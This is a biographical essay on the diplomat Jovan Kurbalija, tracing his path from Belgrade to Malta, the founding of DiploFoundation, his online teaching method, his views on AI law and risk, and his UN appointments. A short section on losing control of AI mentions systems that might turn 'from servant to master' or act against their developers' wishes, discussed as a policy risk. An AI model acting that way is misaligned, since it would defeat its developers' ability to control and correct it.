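# Jovan Kurbalija: from Yugoslav diplomat to founder of DiploFoundation

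## From the Belgrade foreign ministry to a foundation in Malta, 1990–2002

Jovan Kurbalija is a former Yugoslav diplomat who directs DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, with a particular interest in small and developing states. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-supported forum and information service on digital policy. *Jovan Kurbalija*, his profile on Diplo's Digital Watch site, lists several United Nations appointments. In the latest, in 2018 and 2019, he was one of two executive directors of the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation.

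That panel is the most direct link between his career and the international politics of the internet and artificial intelligence. Its recommendations fed into a UN roadmap and then into preparations for the Global Digital Compact, as the Swiss president Ignazio Cassis (2022) recounted in *Digital Diplomacy*, a speech in Malta. UN member states adopted the Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, in September 2024. Kurbalija has also taught officials who follow and negotiate such agreements since the 1990s, a contribution that is slower and harder to measure.

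Digital diplomacy means both diplomats' use of digital tools and diplomacy about digital matters. A foreign ministry practises it when it searches its archive with software, and so does a delegation that negotiates rules on data protection. Older texts use "e-diplomacy" or "cyber diplomacy" for much the same thing, though the prefixes have since taken on different meanings. In *A Digital Diplomacy Profile for Malta* (2024), Malta's foreign ministry associates "e-" with commerce, "cyber" with security and crime, and "digital" with gaps in development, in a passage it adapted from Diplo. The ministry also treats the digital world as a new environment for diplomacy. Kurbalija, in *25 years of digital (and) diplomacy*, finds the same idea in a paper he wrote in 1996, and gives the example of a state that would once have wanted representation in Detroit but now needs it in the San Francisco Bay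 Area.

Internet governance is how states, companies, engineers and civil society make shared rules, standards and decisions for the internet. No single body does this work. In Geneva alone, according to Cassis, the International Telecommunication Union discusses technical standards, the UN Human Rights Council discusses internet shutdowns, and the World Trade Organization discusses data regulation. A large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each, but a small one may have only a handful of diplomats to cover them all. That shortage is a large part of the case for an organisation like Diplo.

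### A short diplomatic career

Most of what is known about Kurbalija's time in the Yugoslav service comes from the recollections of a colleague, Milan Jazbec. In *It was 20 years ago today*, a tribute for Diplo's twentieth anniversary, Jazbec describes a morning in 1990 at the Federal Ministry of Foreign Affairs in Belgrade, when someone from human resources brought in a newcomer and said, "This is Jovan. He will be working with you." In 1991 Jazbec left for Klagenfurt, Austria, as a consul, and Kurbalija left for Malta to study diplomacy. A year later Kurbalija was still in Malta and Jazbec was still in Klagenfurt, but as the consul of Slovenia.

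His time at the ministry was therefore brief, perhaps a year. Neither Jazbec nor the biographical notes that Diplo and its partners publish give his rank or duties, or mention a posting abroad. In the preface to *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, Kurbalija (2025) recalls his first days as a young diplomat in the early 1990s, when he divided his time between meetings and the new tools of email and databases, and when senior colleagues distrusted the technology that his peers liked.

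Still, there is no good reason to doubt that he was a diplomat. The academy he joined in Malta ran a master's course for diplomats and later added one for everyone else. Its first director, Dietrich Kappeler, a Swiss lawyer and former diplomat, remembered him as a diplomat from Yugoslavia in the second year's intake. Kappeler was speaking to the foreign affairs committee of Malta's parliament in February 2005, and the transcript, the Kamra tad-Deputati's *Kumitat Permanenti dwar l-Affarijiet Barranin u Ewropej* (2005), is the fullest account of these years by someone who was there. The account needs to be read with some care, because Kappeler had by then been president of Diplo's board for two years and had come to present its work to the politicians of a founding state.

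He explains that Kurbalija stayed because Yugoslavia fell apart during his studies and, "for reasons of incompatibility with the then ruling elite", he was not keen to become a Serbian diplomat. Kurbalija asked whether he could remain and teach the students to use computers, and the academy agreed. Writing about the same months, Kurbalija says the break-up taught him that states are temporary constructions but diplomacy persists, since each new state promptly sets up a diplomatic service. Jazbec's change of flag in Klagenfurt is a fair example.

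His education is better documented than his diplomatic service. BIDD's *Who is who in Digital and Public Diplomacy*, a Serbian directory, lists a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate in law from the University of Belgrade, and a master's in diplomacy from the Maltese academy, but gives no dates. Kurbalija puts the Maltese degree in 1991 and says he wrote his thesis on artificial intelligence in diplomacy and international law. That would be an early date for the subject, and it rests on his own recollection more than thirty years later.

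### An academy between Malta and Switzerland

The Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies (MEDAC) at the University of Malta was in its second year when it took him in. Its origins explain much about Diplo's, because the same two governments funded both and some of the same people ran them.

Kappeler traced the idea to a UNESCO meeting in Malta in 1987, which endorsed a regional school for diplomats but had no money for one. David Attard, a Maltese professor of law, later went to Geneva to collect a prize for his work on the law of the sea. There he described the project to the director of the Graduate Institute of International Studies, who took him to the Swiss foreign ministry in Berne. The ministry was looking for ways to work more with Malta. It sent a team in 1989, and Kappeler arrived in February 1990 and settled the details in about ten days. The two governments signed their agreement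 on 12 July 1990, according to the *Switzerland* entry in the Maltese foreign ministry's treaty list.

Teaching began that October with seven students. Three were from Yugoslavia, and Kurbalija followed them a year later. The academy had a third of an office in the law faculty and one room across the corridor that served as both classroom and library. The faculty's secretary took the academy's telephone calls.

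Guido de Marco, who became Malta's foreign minister in May 1990, wrote in MEDAC's newsletter in 2005 that the region needed diplomats "trained to think Mediterranean". Students on the academy's course for diplomats had to come from a Mediterranean country, a rule later extended to include the Black Sea. The rule made sense for a regional school but would become awkward for a unit whose subject was not tied to any region.

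### The Malta unit

Kurbalija is usually said to have established the Unit for Information Technology and Diplomacy at MEDAC in 1992. This is probably right in substance, but it is less well supported than its many appearances suggest. The College of Europe, Indonesia's foreign ministry and Digital Watch all print the same sentence, which calls him "a pioneer in the field of cyber diplomacy since 1992". The author's note in his own book *An Introduction to Internet Governance* has the same date and much of the same wording. Institutions that invite a speaker usually print the biography he sends them, so all of these notes should count as a single source, most likely Diplo.

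Kappeler, who directed the academy until 1993, supports the outline but does not give the date. By his account, there was no single founding moment. Kurbalija began by teaching students to use computers, then argued that this skill was of little use unless they knew what a diplomat might want a computer for. That led to the idea of studying how information technology could be applied in diplomacy.

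The surviving documents from the time start a little later and use a different name for the unit. The Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies' *Cooperation and Security in the Mediterranean* (1996) lists him (misspelt) among the observers at a MEDAC conference in March 1996, as "Head, Unit for Computer Applications in Diplomacy". The phrase was already in use two years earlier, as Rashica's *The Evolution of Digital Diplomacy* (2026) cites a Diplo web page, dated 1994, on a "First workshop on computer applications in diplomacy". The familiar title may well be a later one that biographers then applied to 1992. The older name better suits the early work, which was largely practical.

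The unit's first large task was to computerise the Maltese foreign ministry. De Marco took an interest and told the academy to go ahead, and Kurbalija started the job with the ministry's head of multilateral affairs. Kappeler told the committee that Kurbalija had the minister start the system by pressing a button, and that someone had to guide his finger to it. Within a month, Kappeler said, de Marco was on the internet so often that his permanent secretary knew not to disturb him. The story shows that Kurbalija had a real foreign ministry to learn from early on and a minister on his side, but it comes from a friendly witness and doesn't show whether the ministry worked any better afterwards.

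Kurbalija has taught courses on the effects of information technology on diplomacy since 1994, according to his own note in *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. A first conference took place in November 1995, after the head of the Swiss development agency promised to find money for an interesting programme. It became an annual event co-sponsored by the Commonwealth, and the eleventh was due in 2005. A postgraduate course at the University of Malta began in 1997.

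The unit also published on subjects ranging from the internet as a working tool for diplomats to the language of diplomacy. An older biographical note, CircleID's *Director of DiploFoundation & Head of Geneva Internet Platform*, credits Kurbalija with knowledge management systems, databases and online courses, but gives no dates and does not identify who used them. In 2005 Kappeler described one such program, which let a diplomat find the relevant papers in an archive without reading them all. He also described six-week courses that students took entirely online. Neither he nor the biographical notes make clear how much of this existed before 2002.

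Jazbec comes close to crediting Kurbalija with inventing digital diplomacy when he calls him "the first one who understood" that the internet was the perfect tool for teaching and learning diplomacy. Jazbec knew the Belgrade office first-hand, but he writes that the two men did not meet between 1991 and a reunion in Geneva many years later, after which Jazbec began to teach and write for Diplo. His account of what happened in Malta is therefore that of a friend repeating what he later heard.

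The claim is also factually wrong if digital diplomacy means using electronic tools for diplomatic work, because others did this before Kurbalija. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *The Global Information Revolution and International Conflict Management*, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, used a satellite telephone in 1982 to stay in direct contact with his envoy during a crisis in Lebanon, because events were moving faster than cables could be exchanged. In 1990, more than a year before Kurbalija arrived in Malta, Kappeler himself came there with a portable computer and a small printer and produced the academy's founding papers in his hotel room. He called this "a small prefiguration" of Diplo.

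Others outside Malta also had the idea of studying the subject. In the late 1990s the United States Institute of Peace held a conference on what it called virtual diplomacy and kept a list of the press reviews, one of which, from a London newspaper, had "Digital Diplomacy" in its headline. Kurbalija's own history of the field makes the notion of an inventor seem odd, because he argues that diplomacy and technology have shaped each other since the first written messages and that no one culture invented either.

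There is good evidence for a more modest claim, that he was among the first people to teach the subject in its own right and to keep teaching it. The 1994 workshop, the 1995 conference and the 1996 list of observers all support this, and Kappeler's testimony is consistent with them. Finding out whether anyone elsewhere had started sooner would require the records of other diplomatic academies, which none of the people who call him a pioneer seem to have checked.

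### Independence in 2002

By the end of the decade the unit had outgrown its host. Kappeler told Malta's House of Representatives that the unit's students had come from the Caribbean, the Pacific, Asia and Africa from the outset, which did not fit an academy for the Mediterranean. Cyberspace had no borders, he said, so it became necessary to give a proper personality to "this thing which we called Diplo".

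On 30 October 2002, the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation authorised Switzerland's ambassador to Malta to sign a "Deed of Foundation", according to another *Switzerland* entry in the Maltese foreign ministry's treaty list. The entry does not name the new body, but the date is consistent with Diplo's founding. Diplo became an independent non-profit foundation in November, and Kappeler became chair of its board in December. MEDAC continued to operate alongside Diplo. Switzerland and Malta had signed a third additional protocol to their agreement on the academy in February 2002, also in the treaty list.

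Kappeler's phrase helps to explain why some pages date Diplo from the unit's founding, since people at MEDAC may already have been calling the unit's activities Diplo. *DiPLO*, a page from the electronic commerce partnership eTrade for all, labels the organisation "Created in 1992" a few lines above a text stating that two governments established it in 2002. The work began in the early 1990s, but the foundation dates from 2002.

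DiploFoundation's legal founders were Malta and Switzerland. Kurbalija, whose unit became the foundation, is usually called its founding director. *Collaborating with the "Diplo-Foundation"*, by the Embassy of Italy in Malta, calls Alex Sceberras Trigona, who was also among the observers at the 1996 conference, a founder member.

The two governments' aims for Diplo are less certain than their role as its founders. Cassis said in 2022 that they gave it a mandate to help small and developing states take part in internet governance. He is a good authority on who founded Diplo, but a poor judge of how well it has done. He was speaking as the president and foreign minister of a founding state, at an event that Diplo had organised, with Kurbalija in the audience, and in the same speech he praised Diplo for supporting Switzerland's digital foreign policy. His ministry, the Swiss Federal Department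 of Foreign Affairs, also helps to fund Diplo, which it describes in *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta* as a jointly established foundation that Switzerland co-finances.

Hindsight may also have shaped his account of the mandate. Internet governance became a major diplomatic subject with the World Summit on the Information Society, whose first phase met in Geneva in 2003, a year after Diplo was founded. When Kappeler explained Diplo to the Maltese committee in 2005, he spoke mainly of teaching diplomats from anywhere in the world to use information technology, and of courses on bilateral diplomacy, language and intercultural communication. Helping small and developing states was probably part of the plan from the beginning, given the unit's existing students and the development agency's funding. The founders may have had internet governance specifically in mind, but the text of the deed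 would be much better evidence of that than a speech twenty years later.

A unit of an academy within a university became a foundation with its own board, free to recruit from any region and to open offices where it liked. *MEDAC Foundation Officially set up* (The Malta Independent, 2006) reports that MEDAC, Diplo's parent academy, gained legal personality as a foundation only in January 2006, after Diplo had done so. This formal separation was less obvious from outside. Michael Asciak, one of the members of parliament who questioned Kappeler in 2005, admitted that he could not tell the two institutions apart, and Kappeler answered that Diplo was "a child of the Academy which has now become independent". The University of Malta still awarded the diploma for Diplo's main course, which gave Diplo recognition that a young foundation could hardly have won alone.

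By then Diplo had its headquarters in Malta and an office in Geneva, close to the international organisations. A third office, in Belgrade, produced most of its publications. Kappeler told the committee that Diplo chose Belgrade because many highly qualified people in Serbia were out of work.

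## What he has taught and written

Kurbalija has taught one subject for three decades, mostly to working diplomats and mostly through Diplo. His longest university connection is with the University of Malta. According to his author page on the technology site CircleID, he oversaw its postgraduate diploma in diplomacy and information technology from 1997, and students on the course negotiated a fictitious international convention for the internet. No general treaty on the internet existed then or exists now.

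Kurbalija has taught at other universities as a visitor, and none of the sources cited here mentions a permanent chair. The author's note under *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), one of his articles on AI, calls him a visiting professor at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute in Bruges. The College of Europe also lists the Diplomatic Academy of Vienna, the University of St. Gallen and the University of Southern California among the places where he lectures, but gives no titles or dates. In the fourth edition of his textbook, Kurbalija adds that he "has lectured" at the Clingendael institute in the Netherlands, the Graduate Institute in Geneva and the UN Staff College. That phrase can refer to a single talk. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2015) in Singapore, for example, reported only one, on 13 March 2015.

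### How a Diplo course works

Kurbalija gave the fullest account of the teaching method in *Online Course on Internet Governance*, a paper he wrote after the first phase of the World Summit on the Information Society. He observed that delegates had struggled to form clear positions, and that smaller countries often covered the whole process with one generalist in Geneva. He offered them a 12-week online course that gave two weeks to each group of issues, the first for learning about them and the second for negotiating over them.

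On Monday and Tuesday of the first week, students read a lecture text and attached comments to passages, which classmates and lecturers then answered. The lecturer marked students on the number and quality of their comments and sorted the comments by problem. A test on Wednesday, sometimes with a crossword of technical acronyms, showed what the class hadn't understood, and a live online session on Thursday covered it. The lecturer summed up on Friday. The comments stayed on the text so later classes could read earlier classes' questions.

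In the second week each participant took a role, such as China, the European Union, Singapore, the World Trade Organization or a business association, and the lecturers acted as the secretariat. Participants added their amendments to an online draft declaration. The secretariat merged these into a new version, and the class met online to negotiate it under formal rules, asking the chair for the floor and raising points of order. If they could not agree, the secretariat might set up a drafting committee or call a vote. Afterwards, in a "reality check", the lecturers judged how closely each participant had kept to the position the real country or organisation would probably have taken.

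Diplo still uses most of this. Its classes have up to 30 students, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Students comment on the lecture text through the week, do group tasks, quizzes and simulations, and meet the lecturer at the end in a text chat or on Zoom. Kishan Rana, a retired Indian diplomat who has taught for Diplo for over twenty years, said in a Diplo magazine (2022) that a class of 15 or 20 leaves between 50 and 80 comments on a lecture of some 4,000 words, and that each student sets aside up to eight hours a week. Some students prefer typing to video for the live session because several conversations can run at once and video connections are still poor in places.

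The method plainly suits officials who work full time in distant time zones and whose ministries could not spare them for a term abroad. It is harder to say how much they learn. Kurbalija reported very positive feedback on the simulation and Rana wrote of "deep learning", but both men taught the courses, and neither compared their students with diplomats trained in other ways.

The internet governance course has also become much shorter. By 2024 it lasted ten weeks and could earn nine credits from the University of Malta, according to Diplo's *Introduction to Internet Governance online course (2024)*. The next run, in June 2027, will take five weeks and lead to Diplo's own certificate, according to Diplo's *Introduction to Internet and Digital Governance online course*. Kurbalija is one of its four lecturers. The description lists quizzes and exercises but does not mention a negotiation,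 and each module lasts seven days, which is too short for the two-week cycle he designed.

### Environment, topics and tools

Much of the teaching follows a three-part framework from Kurbalija's 1996 paper, in which technology creates a new environment for diplomacy, puts new topics on the agenda of states, and gives diplomats new tools.

In his 2025 history of the field, Kurbalija discusses AI under all three headings. The environment changes because data and semiconductors have become sources of power, and the United States and China compete over them. New topics include autonomous weapons and the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. The new tools include software that can summarise a negotiation, draft a report or search a ministry's archive.

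A small foreign ministry can use the frame as a checklist. It has to know which companies and governments control the AI systems the country relies on, and it has to speak for the country when autonomous weapons come up in Geneva. It must also decide whether its officials may draft confidential reports with a foreign company's chatbot. That decision about a tool also affects the country's environment, because it influences how dependent the country becomes. Kurbalija emphasises this kind of feedback between tools and environment. His own example is the printing press, which helped to consolidate national languages and identities. The states that emerged had to formalise their relations, notably in the Peace of Westphalia, and their negotiators then wanted better ciphers.

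He returned to the 1996 paper 25 years later, in an essay that Diplo reprinted in the same magazine, and was pleasantly surprised. The vocabulary had dated, but he thought the framework was still valid. He admitted that he had clearly missed machine learning, a large omission for someone who had written his master's thesis on AI. He had been thinking of expert systems, which follow rules written by people, and had not allowed for systems that learn from data.

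I think his verdict is fair, but the frame's survival is less impressive than it sounds. Its three headings would fit almost any technology, and he applies them himself to writing and the telegraph. Diplomats can use them to decide where to look but not to forecast, so Kurbalija could overlook the most important development in AI and his frame would still hold. In the 2025 book he calls his wider method a "heuristic device", which seems right. The frame has also been a useful corrective. He complains that after the Arab Spring researchers concentrated on Facebook and Twitter, a small part of one heading, and neglected the negotiating and reporting that make up most of diplomats' work.

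The frame rests on Kurbalija's belief in continuity. In *Diplomacy in the Age of Information Technology* (1999), he already held that most inventions had influenced diplomacy without challenging the nature of its procedures. He takes much the same view of law.

### *An Introduction to Internet Governance*

His best-known book grew out of a booklet, *Internet Governance: Issues, Actors and Divides*, which Diplo published with the Global Knowledge Partnership, a development network. The booklet appears to date from 2004, judging by the title of a 2014 event, *10 years of internet governance book 10 thousand copies 10 languages*, held at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on the subject. Kurbalija's summary of the booklet and the library description of the book's 2016 edition share a passage on why the internet, though digital, needs an "analogue" approach to governance,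 with a range of options and compromises instead of true and false.

The book divides its subject into what Kurbalija calls baskets. His early course had five: infrastructure and standards, law, commerce, development, and society and culture. Digital Watch's *Briefing for Geneva Permanent Missions* (2014), the outline of a course for diplomats in Geneva, still listed human rights in the sociocultural basket, beside content policy and multilingualism. By the book's 2016 edition, Kurbalija had made human rights and security separate baskets, for a total of seven.

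The baskets help newcomers because they resemble the way governments already divide their work. A trade official can start with the economic issues and a lawyer with the legal ones. But the hardest disputes rarely fit in one basket. Encryption, for example, is a technical standard, a security problem and a protection for human rights, so a ministry that gives each basket to a different official may end up with three positions on it.

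The sixth edition appeared in 2014 and the seventh in December 2016. That month, Aguero Minano (2016), in *Introduction to Internet Governance*, told a mailing list that the seventh was free to read online. The notice for the 2014 event says many universities use the book as a textbook but names none. Better evidence comes from outside Diplo. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists Kurbalija's 2014 edition as a resource for teaching cybercrime at universities, and Nigeria's communications regulator hosts the 2016 edition on its website.

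Counts of the translations differ, mainly because they date from different years. Publicity for the 2014 event gave ten languages. A College of Europe note written in 2019 or later gives nine translations, which would match the earlier figure if English was the tenth language. By February 2025, his author's note at Modern Diplomacy gave 11. All three figures probably come from Diplo or from Kurbalija himself.

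### Law for people, not for tools

Kurbalija doubts that AI needs much law of its own. In *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT*, published as governments met in Paris in February 2025 to discuss AI, he reminded them that the Babylonian king Hammurabi held a builder responsible if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. He argues that law governs relations among people, whatever tools they use. He cites the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who joked in 1996 that the internet needed its own law no more than the horse had. Someone defamed by an algorithm can already sue for libel, and the victim of a faulty self-driving car can rely on product liability.

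In CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation*, he proposes that legislators check, layer by layer, what existing law already covers before they pass an AI law. He finds that hardware is already subject to technical standards, environmental rules and export controls. Privacy and copyright laws cover data, though he concedes that lawsuits such as the *New York Times*'s against OpenAI have exposed weaknesses in them. The uses of AI fall under almost the whole legal system, from contract to criminal law.

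He places the debates about AI safety in the remaining layer, algorithms and capabilities, and names no existing law that covers it. By his own test, then, the layer that most worries safety researchers is the one with a gap. He says only that regulators had relied on measures such as computing power, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then showed that a powerful model did not need as much of it. This is a good objection to thresholds based on computing power, but he does not consider a law that would apply to models that show dangerous abilities in tests, however much computing power went into them.

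His main target is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He would revise that immunity before writing any new AI law. In *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, published by CircleID, he traces the problem to 8 February 1996, when the American writer John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments in Davos and President Clinton signed the act into law in Washington. According to Kurbalija, Barlow's myth of a separate cyberspace was used to excuse the immunity. He says no such space exists, since every message travels through cables and servers in some country. Yet companies now worth trillions of dollars still have a protection that Congress designed for a fragile young industry.

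Kurbalija's pairing of Barlow's declaration with Section 230 is perhaps too neat. Barlow wrote the declaration to protest the act that contains Section 230, which also restricted indecent material online, so he was hardly trying to justify it. More seriously, Section 230 protects companies that carry other people's content, but a chatbot generates its own sentences, and it is far from obvious that the immunity covers them. If it does not, repealing Section 230 would remove less of the problem than Kurbalija expects. Because it is an American statute, it is also no guide to what lawmakers in Brussels or Nairobi should do.

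Others see the same problem but don't accept his solution. Dylan Moses, in a Harvard Law Review note summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Section 230* (2025), also warns against repeating the mistakes of the early internet. But he thinks generative AI strains the old rules on platform liability, and he proposes new principles for governing it. An article on the legal site Lawfare agrees that governments should enforce existing laws but argues that machine learning is too new and its effects too wide for those laws to be enough.

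I think the best argument for new law is that lawsuits come after the harm. They also require a victim who can prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developers understand poorly, and a defendant with enough money to pay. That may be adequate for a biased hiring tool, but not for an accident that kills thousands of people. A duty to test the system before release would do more good there than any damages afterwards.

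Kurbalija's own comparisons also support writing laws for particular industries and technologies. He complains that carmakers must recall faulty vehicles and drug companies are liable for their products, while AI companies escape such obligations. But carmakers issue recalls under statutes written for cars, drug companies need approval before they can sell a medicine, and Hammurabi's rule was written for builders. The European data protection regulation, which he lists among the existing tools, was itself a new law for a technological problem not long ago.

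He would still allow new rules "exceptionally", and he expects courts to adapt the old ones to AI as they did for the internet. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, independently supports his view, arguing that rapid technological change does not require equally rapid lawmaking and that fear makes for bad laws. That argument is a reasonable answer to people who want a statute for every invention, but it does not address the point about timing, and I have found no reply to that point in his articles.

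### Losing control of AI

Kurbalija has written about the loss of control over advanced AI, though briefly and without much interest in how it might happen. His fullest treatment, *How can we deal with AI risks?*, came a week after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It divided the risks into short-term ones such as job losses, medium-term ones such as monopolies, and long-term ones, in which AI might turn "from servant to master" and threaten human survival. Kurbalija did not dismiss the long-term risks, but he objected to an "oversized focus" on them and noted that the summit's declaration mentioned short-term risks only in passing and medium-term ones not at all. For the unknowns, he recommended scenario building and the precautionary principle, as in climate policy.

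An article in Time uses the same comparison with climate change to reach a more urgent conclusion. If AI systems smarter than people are twenty years away, there is little time to build global institutions, so governments have to work on present and future dangers together. Kurbalija would agree that governments have to work on both together, but he differs on emphasis, and in 2023 that disagreement was fairly mild.

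By 2025 his position on AI risk had hardened. In *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT*, he discusses rogue AI under the heading "Vigilance, not hysteria" and defines the precautionary principle as acting only when risks are very likely to occur. The principle usually means nearly the opposite, that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction when the possible harm is grave. On his definition, a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe would not call for any action. The definition is also hard to reconcile with his advice in 2023, when he suggested the principle because the risks were unknown.

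In a January 2026 webinar recorded in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), Kurbalija said that large language models were reaching their limits and were not getting substantively better. He also doubted that agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would be a critical development that year. But models improved a great deal during 2026, and their use as agents became central to how people work with them.

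Much of his legal theory depends on AI remaining a tool for which a court can hold a person responsible. People who fear losing control of AI worry about systems that act against their developers' wishes. A court could still make the developer pay, but the threat of a lawsuit only prevents harm if the developer knows how to prevent it. Kurbalija doesn't discuss what should happen if developers don't know how.

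### Knowledge in a few hands

He writes with most conviction about the medium-term danger of AI. In 2023 he warned that within five to ten years a few companies might control the world's AI knowledge as they already controlled its data, and he saw competition law, data protection and intellectual property as possible remedies. Later, in an interview with the broadcaster Léman Bleu that Digital Watch summarised, he feared that collective knowledge would be "privatised, commodified, and sold back to us".

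He distinguishes this from the familiar worry about privacy. In the January webinar, he said that data is only an ingredient. When an AI assistant summarises a meeting, the company behind it may also capture the participants' reasoning and experience. On this view, a foreign ministry that sends all its drafts through such a service could gradually hand over the judgement that makes its diplomats worth employing. Kurbalija calls losing the ability to choose "techno-slavery". The phrase is overblown, but the concern is practical for any ministry that handles secrets.

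His remedy is bottom-up AI, in which institutions and individuals run small models on their own servers, or even on their phones, and keep the knowledge that goes into them. He calls this technically feasible, affordable and ethically desirable, and says that Diplo does it. He cares whether the model stays under its owner's control or sends information back to a central system. Complete independence is evidently difficult, since Digital Watch also reports that he counted close to 500 connections between Diplo's systems and other AI tools, each a possible way in for an attacker.

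Kurbalija's legal principle is that those who develop, deploy and benefit from a technology should answer for the harm it does. Bottom-up AI would spread power more widely, but it would make this principle harder to apply. If a ministry downloads a free model, alters it and runs it on its own server, the original developer may not know the ministry is using it. The principle covers both, but a court would have to decide how much each owes.

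## His appointments at the United Nations, 2004–2019

Kurbalija's first UN appointment came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which had prompted his online course. At the summit's Geneva phase, in December 2003, governments could not agree on who should run the internet. They asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group to prepare for the second phase, in Tunis in November 2005.

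### The Working Group on Internet Governance

Much of the quarrel was about the United States' control over the root zone file, the master list of top-level internet domains such as .com and .uk. Changes to the file needed the US government's approval. Other governments wanted a share of that control, while many of the engineers and private bodies that ran the network wanted to limit governments' role.

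The Working Group on Internet Governance had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who served as individuals on an equal footing. Nitin Desai, an Indian economist who had managed a decade of UN summits, chaired it. The group met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. Its 2005 report lists Kurbalija among the members as Diplo's director. It also lists three fellows "in association with DiploFoundation" who were part of the small secretariat during the last month.

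The group is best known for defining internet governance as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Under this definition, governments, the private sector and civil society all take part "in their respective roles". The definition settled two disputes by extending the subject beyond names and addresses to matters such as spam, cybercrime and development, and by establishing that governance was not for governments alone. But it left the respective roles undefined, and Drake (2016) concedes in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, a collection of members' recollections, that the group did little to clarify them, although the summit had asked it to. The heads of government still adopted the definition in Tunis.

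The members could not agree on American control, so they offered four models. One would have created a Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN, to take over the functions of the US Department of Commerce. Under another, no new oversight body was needed. The members did agree that the world lacked a place where everyone could discuss internet policy, and their proposal for one became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

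Desai's preface to Drake's collection describes how people who distrusted one another reached even this much agreement. The engineers were used to a rough consensus that ignored extreme views, or, in his words, "everybody but the nut cases". Diplomats expected a single dissenter to be able to block agreement, and activists exaggerated their dissent to be heard. Desai banned personal attacks and had every member help with the drafting. Drake recalls that officials sometimes threw non-governmental participants out of meetings in the summit's first phase, and he credits the group with making the second phase more open. Both men belonged to the group they praise, but non-governmental participants did gain more access to meetings.

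Kurbalija's own contribution is harder to identify. He had presented a classification of internet governance issues at an International Telecommunication Union workshop in February 2004, and followed it with a paper in October, a month before the group first met. The group sorted the issues into four areas, which do not match the five baskets he was using at the time. In his chapter for Drake's collection, he measured how much of the group's report dealt with each of the seven baskets he had adopted by then. Infrastructure and standards took up 43 per cent, and human rights 3 per cent.

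The same chapter contains better evidence that others adopted his scheme. In 2015 the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development mapped 41 internet policy issues in seven clusters, which had the same names as Diplo's seven baskets. Diplo had completed its list the year before. Coincidence seems unlikely, although Kurbalija does not explain the match.

### Adviser to the forum, and a conference in Brazil

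Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, set up an advisory group of 47 people in May 2006 to help him convene the new forum. Desai chaired this group too and could choose special advisers, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Establishes Advisory Group to Assist Him in Convening Internet Governance Forum* (2006). According to his biographies, Kurbalija was one of these advisers from 2006 to 2010. A UN document, the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Advisory Group Meeting* (2008), supports this for at least one meeting by listing him under "Advisors and others", separately from the members.

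At that meeting, in Geneva in May 2008, the advisory group planned the forum's next session, in Hyderabad. It chose "Internet for All" as the theme, paired workshops with longer debates, and asked people with similar proposals to merge them. This was typical of its work. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who served with Kurbalija on the working group, points out in Drake's collection that the advisory group decides only how to organise the annual meeting, and that the forum has no power to make decisions. An adviser to the group's chairman could therefore influence what people discussed at the forum, but not what governments or companies did afterwards.

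UN officials took part in NETmundial, a conference held in São Paulo in April 2014, but it was not a UN event. It followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, after which Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called for a new approach to internet governance. NETmundial's *High-Level Multistakeholder Committee* lists Kurbalija as one of three civil society representatives on the committee that oversaw the conference's strategy, alongside ministers from twelve countries. He joined the committee's February meeting in Barcelona remotely. NETmundial's *High Level Multistakeholder Committee HLMC Meeting summary report* (2014) reproduces written comments from two other remote participants but none from him.

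NETmundial (2014) counted 1,480 participants from 97 nations, including those online. They approved by rough consensus a statement of principles and a plan for further work, with Cuba, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia dissenting. The statement was not binding, but Kleinwächter valued it highly because people from every group had negotiated the final text together and in the open, which had not happened in either the UN's summit process or the IGF.

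### The High-level Panel and its secretariat

António Guterres announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation on 12 July 2018. FAO's *High Level Panel on Digital Cooperation launched by the UN Secretary General* (2018) quotes him as saying that digital technology was changing the world with unprecedented scale and speed, but international cooperation was "unequal to the challenge". The Panel was to find gaps in policy, research and information and propose ways for countries to work together better. Guterres called it "the first such panel of its kind" in UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology*. It was the first of such breadth, but Annan had brought officials, executives and activists together fourteen years earlier.

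Melinda Gates, of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, co-chaired the 20-member Panel. A small, donor-funded secretariat in New York and Geneva supported the Panel. According to Coyote Communications' *UN Launches High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), Amandeep Singh Gill of India and Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia headed the secretariat. Gill was a diplomat who had recently chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons.

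Several biographies of Kurbalija leave Gill out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, printed a version of the Digital Watch note at the time. It says that Kurbalija was on leave from Diplo and the Geneva Internet Platform, but calls him the secretariat's executive director. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, called him executive director of the Panel itself. His current profile gives the accurate title, "co-Executive Director".

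A panel's members have other jobs, so the secretariat's staff arrange meetings, collect outside opinions, prepare drafts and look for wording that members who disagree can accept. This Panel heard from interviewees and received written contributions from organisations as different as Microsoft and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American human rights group. Its members met in person in September 2018 and January 2019, according to IISD (2019), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. With so few meetings, the staff probably did much of the drafting under Gill and Kurbalija's supervision.

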